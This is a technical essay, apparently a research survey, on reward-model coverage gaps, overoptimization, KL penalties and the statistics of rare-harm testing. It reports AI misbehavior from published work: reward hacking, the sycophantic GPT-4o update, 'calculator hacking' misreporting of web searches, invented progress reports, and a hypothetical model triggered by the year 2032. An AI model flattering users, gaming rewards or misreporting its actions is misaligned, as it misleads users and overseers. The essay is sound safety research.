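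A reward model can fail on ordinary responses when the user's preference is unfamiliar. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in different styles for each prompt and tested whether reward models could pick the one that suited a particular user's preference. The best of 24 reward models succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Missing mass can't detect this kind of gap, because all four styles could be common in the training data even though the data lacks users who want something different from the majority.

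Many experiments also use a larger reward model to supply the "true" preferences. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) does this and warns that a reference model's agreement with labels on a fixed dataset doesn't show that its preferences are reliable on responses from later policies. The accuracies for the four datasets above have a similar limitation, because Pukdee and colleagues used another reward model to relabel the test set. If that model shares a shortcut with the reward models being tested, the mistakes they have in common count as correct.

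## How optimization moves a policy into unseen behavior

The 3% missing mass in the example of 10,000 labeled responses applies to the policy that wrote them. Developers then use the reward model to change what the policy produces. If the reward model gives high scores to some unseen types of response, optimization makes those types more common, and the unseen share can rise far above 3%.

### How fast 3% can grow

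Suppose the reward model overrates unseen behavior so badly that every unseen type outscores every seen one. Best-of-$N$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ responses, then selects an unseen type whenever the $N$ responses include at least one. Each response belongs to a seen type with probability 0.97, so the chance of ending up with an unseen type is

$$1-0.97^N.$$

The probability is about 39% with 16 responses and 86% with 64. For types with fewer than five labels, which make up an estimated 10.8% of the policy's responses, it would be 84% with 16 responses if the reward model overrated all of these types.

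Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so there is no $N$ to count. Researchers usually measure the change with the KL divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the original is measured in nats and is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If the policy stops producing outputs that made up half of its original probability, and doubles the probability of everything else, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

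To find how little movement could put half of all outputs in unseen types, we can sort responses into just two outcomes, unseen and seen. Their probabilities are 0.03 and 0.97 before training and 0.5 and 0.5 afterwards, so the KL divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.03}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.97}=1.41-0.33=1.08\text{ nats}.$$

Merging responses into two groups can never increase the KL divergence, so any policy that reaches this share must have a divergence of at least 1.08 nats. The divergence is exactly 1.08 nats if the policy keeps the relative frequencies within each group the same. The table gives results for other shares, and for unseen types that start at one in a million.

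| Unseen share after training | KL needed, starting from 3% | KL needed, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 nats | 1.1 nats |
| 50% | 1.08 nats | 6.2 nats |
| 90% | 2.8 nats | 12.1 nats |
| 100% | 3.5 nats | 13.8 nats |

Rarer behavior takes more optimization to reach, but the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If the unseen types are 30,000 times rarer, making them half of all outputs takes less than six times as much optimization. Real training runs can go much further than any figure in the table. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports experiments in which some policies moved more than 200 nats.

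### Why the actual shift is usually smaller

These are worst cases because they assume that the reward model overrates every unseen type. If the overrated types make up only a tenth of the unseen probability, best-of-16 selects one of them 4.7% of the time and best-of-64 does so 17% of the time. If the reward model scores unseen types much like seen ones, the unseen share stays close to 3% after selection.

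The calculations also assume that unseen types are equally likely on every prompt. Suppose instead that they make up 30% of the responses to a tenth of the prompts and never occur on the rest. The average is still 3%, but optimization cannot raise the unseen share above 10%, because the other prompts have no unseen responses to select.

Some of the KL divergence from optimization also comes from changes unrelated to unseen types, such as a more formal tone. Best-of-$N$ sampling has a KL divergence of about $\ln N-(N-1)/N$. In the worst case, it takes 23 responses to reach an unseen share of one half, which gives a divergence of 2.2 nats, twice the minimum needed for that share. The extra divergence comes from choosing among the unseen responses as well as choosing them over seen ones. Over a response of several hundred words, small wording changes can add up to many nats without changing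 the behavior type, so a KL divergence of 200 nats doesn't show that all of the policy's responses are of unseen types.

Reinforcement learning is also limited to reinforcing responses that the policy produces. In a run with 100,000 sampled responses, a behavior that starts with a one-in-a-million chance per response has about a 10% chance of appearing at all, unless training makes it more likely by reinforcing something similar first.

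### What happens to true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that most later studies follow. Having people judge quality throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

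The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger $b$ means an earlier decline. The best-of-$N$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and falls back to the starting quality at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting quality at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats.

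With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

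Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for policies trained against rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72%. But a reward model's mistakes don't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis in which true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

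#### How much optimization a dataset can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula for the effect of dataset size. In their model, the true scores of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the responses relevant. A dataset of $m$ comparisons contains at most $2m$ responses, so on average at most $2pm$ of them are relevant to a new prompt. The best of $k$ normal draws is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$ above average, which limits what the data can contribute. Moving the policy by $K$ nats can raise the average score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain is therefore at most

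$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pm)\}}.$$

They recommend letting $K$ grow in line with $\ln(pm)$. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the peak gold score for best-of-$N$ with $N$ up to 8,192, or 8 nats. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln m}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak. A curve based on $\ln m$ explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than the first when the labels were noisy. Growth in proportion to $m$ explained only 57%. The experiment therefore shows strongly diminishing returns but doesn't settle the exact formula. The dataset was enlarged by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the result mostly concerns the value of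 covering more prompts.

In the theory, the proxy gives every unlabeled response an average score, so optimization doesn't push the policy toward unseen behavior. Real reward models can overrate unseen behavior. For our example dataset of 5,000 comparisons, if $p$ is 1%, $\ln(pm)$ is 3.9 nats. Just 3.5 nats could put every output in an unseen type, so a KL budget that suits the theory's reward model would give no protection against one that overrates unseen types.

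### Is unseen behavior the cause?

Optimization amplifies any type of response that the reward model overrates, whether seen or unseen. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 labeled responses (5%) contain an apology, and the reward model scores apologies above everything else. Best-of-16 then selects an apology 56% of the time, a larger share than the unseen types reached in the worst case. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In such a case, the proxy score rises and true quality falls even if the missing mass is zero, so we can't conclude from the curve alone that unseen behavior is responsible.

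If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. For example, if the noise has half the variance of the gold score, two thirds of any gain in the proxy score is real. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score did fall in their experiments, so they attributed the decline mainly to the policy leaving the reward model's training distribution. That explanation is plausible, but the gold score could also fall because of a systematic error on familiar behavior, such as the apologies, or because of noise that occasionally produces very large errors.

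*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It calls a response *unsupported* if it contains a token that, according to a model of the reward training data, never follows the preceding text. The researchers collected responses from throughout reinforcement learning, paired each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and gold models ranked the two the same way. The rankings matched on 75.9% of pairs for supported responses but only 58.1% for unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses also rose during training.

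The proxy still got 24% of supported pairs wrong. At these error rates, mistakes on unsupported responses outnumber mistakes on supported ones only when more than about 37% of responses are unsupported. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of being unseen. Unsupported responses became more common later in training, when the policy had already learned to exploit the proxy, and longer responses have more chances to include an unsupported token. A trained language model also gives every token some probability, so the division between supported and unsupported responses depends on a chosen cutoff.

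Dai and colleagues also intervened with a training method that gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the value of supported ones unchanged. With all three proxies they tried, the gold score kept rising under this method, while most of the alternatives overoptimized. It kept rising even at KL divergences where the gold scores of policies trained with a KL penalty had already declined, so the method didn't succeed just by keeping the policy near its starting point. This is the best evidence that unseen behavior caused much of the overoptimization in their setting.

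Reweighting old comparisons to resemble the current policy's responses provides weaker evidence. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports one run in which standard training won 59.6% of comparisons with reference summaries and the full method won 71.7%. But changing only the KL penalty, to measure distance from a more recent policy, raised the win rate to 67.5%. The correction for the change in policy was also very mild, because the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable. A comparison that had become a million times more likely would count only about 1.4% more.

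A cleaner test would train two copies of a reward model on the same number of extra labels, one on unseen types of behavior and the other on familiar types, using responses of similar length and proxy score. If unseen behavior is the main cause of the decline in gold score, the labels on unseen types should delay that decline more.

### KL penalties

Developers commonly limit overoptimization by subtracting a penalty from the reward, so that training maximizes

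$$E_\pi[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. *CriticHack* (2026) uses this formula to predict which outcomes optimization will amplify when a visual reward model scores a robot's behavior.

The formula also limits how much an overrated type's share can grow. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* that if scores lie between 0 and $R$, the log of a response's new probability divided by its old one is at most $R/\beta$. In the worst case, the reward model scores every unseen type $R$ and every seen type zero, which multiplies the odds of producing an unseen type by $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R=1$, an unseen share of 3% can grow to 19% if $\beta=0.5$ and to more than 99% if $\beta=0.1$.

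A strong enough penalty therefore guarantees a low unseen share, but it also limits useful changes. To guarantee that an unseen share of 3% stays below 10%, a developer would have to keep the KL divergence below 0.05 nats, about a thousandth of the 50 nats at which Wolf and colleagues' policies were still well short of collapse. The penalty depends on how likely the starting policy was to write a response, not on how many labels that kind of response has, so it discourages a rare but well-labeled type as much as an equally rare type with no labels.

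In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though they warned that this could depend on their training settings. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) identifies the change in distribution during optimization as the main reason a small training error can lead to high regret. It also proves that similar problems remain when training includes regularization like the KL penalty.

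### Pessimistic reward models

If judges have compared only A and B, a score of 5 for C fits the data as well as a score of −5. Ordinary training could produce either score, but a pessimistic reward model assigns the lower one.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this by training the reward model against its own favorites. After ordinary reward training, their method, PET, repeatedly samples several responses to a prompt, picks the one with the highest score, and lowers that score relative to those of ordinary responses. At the same time, it keeps training on the original comparisons. The reward model $r$ minimizes

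$$V_r(\pi_r)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta L(r),$$

where $V_r$ is the average score that $r$ gives to a policy's responses, $\pi_r$ is best-of-$N$ sampling with $r$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, and $L$ is the usual loss on the comparisons. Here $\beta$ sets the weight of the comparisons. If they support a high score, lowering it increases the loss. If no comparison bears on the score, lowering it costs nothing.

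On a summarization task, PET raised the win rate of best-of-$N$ responses against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then trained a policy with reinforcement learning on the pessimistic scores, without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from its starting point and still performed well, which suggests that moving far does much less harm if the reward model doesn't overrate the responses the policy produces there.

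Xu and colleagues guarantee that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any best-of-$N$ policy that the dataset covers. If the best behavior is missing from the data, pessimism can lower its score along with the scores of bad behavior, and the policy may never learn it. PET also can't remove errors that the comparisons support. If judges' choices taught the reward model to score apologies highly, lowering that score would increase the loss. And because PET corrects responses sampled from the base policy, it would rarely reach a type of response with a probability of one in a million, even though further training could make that type common.

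Another form of pessimism is to train several reward models and use the lowest score, or to lower the scores of responses on which the models disagree. This works if the models make different errors. Dai and colleagues tried both versions with four reward models and still found overoptimization, possibly because all four overrated the same unseen responses.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

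The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the current policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a gold model labeled pairs of its responses, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it.

Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods improved little after the third round. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the scores of later policies stayed above it. Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Even reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round model, which had the same number of labels, so the improvement did not come from extra data alone.

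Restarting each round of training from the original policy was the most reliable choice, because a policy that had already overoptimized was hard to repair, even with a better reward model.

Gao and colleagues predicted diminishing returns from adding rounds. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, their reinforcement learning curve implies a gain of $b\,d\ln k$ over a single round. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,bd$, while going from three to four adds only $0.29\,bd$. The prediction assumes that each round continues from the last, so it doesn't strictly apply when the policy restarts each time.

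Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why fresh data can be efficient. If a batch is large enough, training on it brings the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more of the behavior that matters and leads to a better update. In their model, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ if they all come from the starting policy, and to $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ if they are collected from each updated policy in turn. For an error of 0.01, these factors are 10,000 and 4.6, though the actual numbers also depend on the theorem's constants. The theorem assumes that the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and that a policy of a fairly simple form can match the target exactly.

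Huang and colleagues show that a KL penalty also helps here, because it keeps the best policy from concentrating on responses that other good policies rarely write. The closer a policy is to the best one in penalized value, the better it covers the best one's behavior. But the guarantee depends heavily on the penalty's strength. With scores from 0 to 1 and $\beta=1$, a policy within 0.1 of the best has a coverage coefficient of at most 1.9. With $\beta=0.1$, the same bound requires the policy to be within about $2\times10^{-10}$ of the best.

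### Measuring again after every round

Fresh comparisons improve coverage because they come from a changed policy. But the estimators assume a fixed policy, so pooling all the rounds introduces adaptive bias. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of data collection for future work because their proof assumes that the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on earlier results.

A developer can restore the assumption by pausing training after each round and running the estimator on a random sample from the current checkpoint, with one response per prompt. The responses are then independent draws from one distribution, and the data from earlier rounds is a fixed list to compare them with. The sample can be a small part of the round's data, and the reward model can still train on all the comparisons together, which worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

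Suppose 40 of 1,000 sampled responses match nothing in the earlier data or the rest of the sample, which gives an estimated missing mass of 4%. In the worst case, training that moves the policy 0.94 nats of KL divergence from this checkpoint could raise the unseen share to one half. A round of training often moves the policy further than that, so the developer should sample again when it ends. If 300 of 1,000 responses from the new checkpoint belong to types still missing from the data, the rise from 4% to 30% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer can then label those types before optimizing further.

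## From an unseen fraction to deployment risk

Suppose the developer labels those types, trains again, and finds that 4% of the new checkpoint's responses belong to types missing from the data. She can't tell from that figure whether to release the model. If the model writes a billion responses, about 40 million will be of unseen types, and these could include millions of harmful responses or none.

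### From a share of responses to an amount of harm

The expected harm from unseen behavior is roughly

$$N \times M \times h \times s \times (1-c),$$

where $N$ is the number of responses, $M$ is the unseen share, $h$ is the proportion of unseen responses that are harmful, $s$ is the average severity of a harmful response, and $c$ is the chance that something else catches it in time. If one unseen response in 10,000 is harmful and other safeguards catch 90% of those, 400 harmful responses in a billion reach users. If one in 100 is harmful, 40,000 do. The unseen share is 4% in both cases.

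Harmful responses of seen types need a separate estimate, and they can easily outnumber those of unseen types. If one in 100,000 responses of seen types is harmful, the other 960 million responses include 9,600 harmful ones before any safeguard acts, compared with 4,000 from unseen types in the first example.

The catch rate $c$ is hard to measure for behavior nobody has seen. A filter that blocks 90% of known harmful responses may block far fewer of a new kind, especially if it has the same training data as the reward model. Monitoring after release can catch some of what the filter misses. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user was getting upset, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely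 to contain violations of the company's rules for model behavior. The method needed no list of problems to look for, and it found invented progress reports and code that deleted a user's data. Because it works on past conversations, it can stop a harm from recurring but can't prevent the first case.

Missing mass also weights every unseen response equally. Suppose nearly all of the 4% is unfamiliar recipe layouts, but it also includes one catastrophic type with a probability of one in ten million. That type would occur about 100 times in a billion responses. Removing it would lower the missing mass from 4% to 3.99999%, a change no practical sample could detect. Labeling the most common of the recipe layouts might lower the missing mass to 1% without preventing any of the 100 catastrophes. The risk-weighted blind-spot mass can't correct this for a type that nobody knows about.

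### No failures in 10,000 responses

A more direct approach is to check a random sample of responses for harm. If a proportion $p$ of all responses is harmful, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains no harmful responses is $(1-p)^n$. With 10,000 responses, that chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.03%. If none of the 10,000 is harmful, the 95% upper limit is therefore about 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 harmful responses in a billion, though the true number could be zero. In general, the limit is about $3/n$, so lowering it to one in a billion would take about three billion responses with no harmful ones among them.

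This limit covers both seen and unseen types. In the earlier example of 10,000 responses, the missing mass was 3%, but if judges found no harm in any of the responses, the limit on harmful behavior of all types combined would be 0.03%. So when judges can recognize a harm, looking for it directly gives a much tighter limit on how often it occurs than counting types does. An unseen fraction is more useful for problems nobody has thought to look for.

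Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change someone's mind. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.) Take two possibilities: the model's harm rate is $p$, or it is half that. A test of $n$ independent prompts finds no harm. The probability of that result under the higher rate, divided by its probability under the lower rate, is

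$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, can provide good evidence about a common harm but almost none about a rare one. If $p$ is 1%, $\Lambda$ is 0.073, so a clean result raises the odds of the lower rate about 14-fold. If $p$ is 0.1%, it raises them only 1.3-fold, and if $p$ is 0.01%, it barely changes them.

Kaur then applies this to the decision to deploy. Someone who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely, needs $\Lambda$ to be at most 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts if $p$ is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 921,028 if it is one in 100,000. These counts are for distinguishing a harm rate of $p$ from half that rate. Distinguishing it from zero would take about half as many prompts. At a harm rate of 1%, that is fewer than AdvBench's 520,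 but at 0.1% it is about 4,600, more than twice as many as in the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed.

Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as the practical maximum and concludes that ordinary benchmarks can't certify safety against the rarest harms. I think a large developer could test more, since Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 production responses to check one of their predictions. But seven times as many prompts would only let a benchmark certify safety against harms that are seven times rarer.

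Prompts that come from a few templates give less information than the same number of independent prompts. With 25 variants of each template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, Kaur's approximation divides the sample size by 3.4. Ten thousand such prompts would then be equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate would rise from 0.03% to about 0.1%.

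Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. If a red-team campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a failed campaign is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If it would break the safe model 85% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5. These are Kaur's illustrative numbers, and a developer would have to measure how often the campaign breaks a model known to be unsafe. A campaign of a hundred prompts also counts as only one trial, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

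None of this puts an upper bound on the harm rate in deployment unless the test prompts resemble deployment prompts. Kaur found that the prompts in two attack benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user requests. But those requests came from ordinary use, and real attacks may look more like the benchmarks.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A test that samples one response per query misses a lot of risk. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave models 313 harmful requests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its most likely answer. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74%.

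Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict what will happen at a larger scale. They call the chance that a query produces a given behavior its *elicitation probability*. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds, so that it approximates the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large $n$

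$$-\ln Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-k}.$$

The researchers estimate $A$ and $k$ from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, then extend the curve to the number of queries expected in deployment.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Between these two points, $-\ln Q$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, it reaches 4.1 at one query in 100,000, which predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behavior about 1.7% of the time. A tester who took one response from each of 1,000 queries would probably not have seen the behavior.

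Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of tests of the worst query, they report 72% within a factor of ten and an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake here, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

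The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Its average error rose to 0.14 when no query in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

These forecasts reach further than the Good-Toulmin series, which becomes unreliable soon after the new sample outgrows the old one. They reach further because each query gives a probability instead of a yes or no, and because Jones and colleagues assume a shape for the tail. Jones and colleagues also make the strong assumption that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but real attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than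 the tests, so forecasts for billions of queries remain unchecked. For most of the misuse tests, they measured the probability of one exact sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions.

Estimating an elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the amount needed with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered model. If 200 of 500 answers are harmful and the original model was 4,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is $200/500 \div 4{,}000$, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would take 10,000 answers, on average, to produce one harmful answer. The estimate will usually be too low if the altered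 model doesn't produce the same kinds of harm as the original. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewording of a request could change its probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is weak evidence about the others.

### Using the inside of the model

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, studies events too rare to appear in a sample of any practical size. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester who only supplies inputs would have to convince the model that it is 2032 to expose the bad behavior. Someone who can analyze the model's internals might find the part that checks the date without knowing which inputs would trigger it.

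The experiments so far are much simpler. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a randomly chosen token, such as "tree", would be the top prediction of transformers with one to four layers. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton found them by running each model about a billion times, but allowed each estimation method only about as much computation as 100,000 runs.

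One of the paper's methods records the model's final internal activations on many inputs and splits each into two parts, one that pushes toward the target token and one that contains everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, so a sample of 100,000 inputs gives ten billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the token. It can therefore be sensible even if the token never appeared in the sample. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which isn't quite true of real activations. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the token more likely.

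The search also often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They propose working in stages, each of which keeps the activations closest to producing the token and generates more like them. If eight stages each keep a tenth of the activations, the estimated probability is $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million.

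When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method did better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. For a catastrophic event, a company would probably want recombination for that reason.

Unlike species counts, both lines of research can give a nonzero probability to a harm that has never occurred in a sample, and can distinguish a one-in-a-million harm from a one-in-a-billion one. But both require someone to define the harm beforehand, and low-probability estimation also requires an exact description of the inputs. A species count needs no list of harms, so it can indicate that unknown behavior exists without identifying it. For now, the forecasting method is usable on commercial models, while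 the methods that use internal activations have been shown to work only on toy models.

### Rehearsing a release

Williams and colleagues replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model and looked for both known and new kinds of misbehavior. Before examining how GPT-5.4 behaved after release, they predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003% of responses. They based this threshold on a sample of about 700,000 responses, in which a kind of misbehavior at that rate would appear 20 times on average and have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They assumed that their audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find.

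Although the audit found no new type, a single type just below the threshold could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion responses. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

Their largest error in predicting rates was for a behavior they already knew about, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and then acts as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, rather than from changes in what users asked. Even thousands of examples of calculator hacking might not have prevented this error.

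### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributed the behavior to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

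According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it.

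OpenAI has not published the feedback data, but it says that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. Users can only reward responses they see, so the data must have included agreeable responses, and users rewarded at least some of them. OpenAI also did not measure sycophancy before release. More extreme behavior, such as encouraging impulsive decisions, could have been rare or absent in the data, but we can't tell from OpenAI's accounts.

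A coverage estimate probably would not have flagged the problem. Agreeable responses are common, so a dataset would contain many of them and the estimated missing mass would be low. Changing the weight of a reward signal changes what the model learns but not the data, so any statistic computed from the data stays the same. A very fine grouping might have classed extreme flattery as new, along with a lot of harmless variation.

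Measuring how often a familiar behavior occurs would have been more useful. If unwarranted agreement rose from 5% of 1,000 responses under the old model to 10% under the new one, on the same prompts, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But someone has to decide to measure unwarranted agreement. The user trial was a poor substitute because, like the new reward signal, it relied on whether people liked the answers.

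### Goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) offers better evidence about the reward. It explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that 66.7% of the mentions came from a "Nerdy" personality setting that produced only 2.5% of responses. Those responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses did.

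OpenAI then compared responses to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the responses with "goblin" or "gremlin". The accounts of the sycophancy update include no such direct evidence. The creature words were present and rewarded, but for a long time nobody measured the reward's effect on them.

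The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, even though the reward applied only when that setting was on. Some of the model's responses went into later training data, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5.

That reuse would make a coverage estimate misleading. A creature metaphor might count as a new type when it first appears, but it counts as seen once the model's own responses enter the training data. The missing mass then falls, even though no one has judged whether the behavior is good. Coverage should therefore count only responses that someone has judged. Even then, it would not reveal a reward that favors the wrong thing. OpenAI found that kind of error by comparing scores. The goblin metaphors are mostly harmless, but a more dangerous habit could spread in the same way.

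### Decisions that an unseen fraction can inform

A high unseen fraction can be a reason to delay a release, but a low one is not a reason to go ahead. The estimate is more useful for smaller decisions before release.

The first is where to collect labels. Suppose 2% of the new policy's responses are unfamiliar poems and 0.1% are unfamiliar advice about medication. If a bad score on medication advice does 100 times as much harm as one on a poem, and the reward model is equally unreliable on both, the medication advice has five times the expected harm and should be labeled first. The developer can make this comparison once both types have appeared in a sample from the policy. For harms too rare to appear in the sample, paying red-teamers would work better than labeling more random responses.

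An unseen fraction can also be used to estimate how many responses would be referred if the system *abstained*, which means sending unfamiliar responses to a human judge or a safer fallback instead of trusting the reward model's score. At a million responses a day, an unseen share of 4% means 40,000 referrals, too many for most review teams. If 1% of those involve a serious topic and a filter selects only them, 400 remain. Abstaining on unfamiliar responses would not have stopped the sycophancy update, because flattery would have looked familiar.

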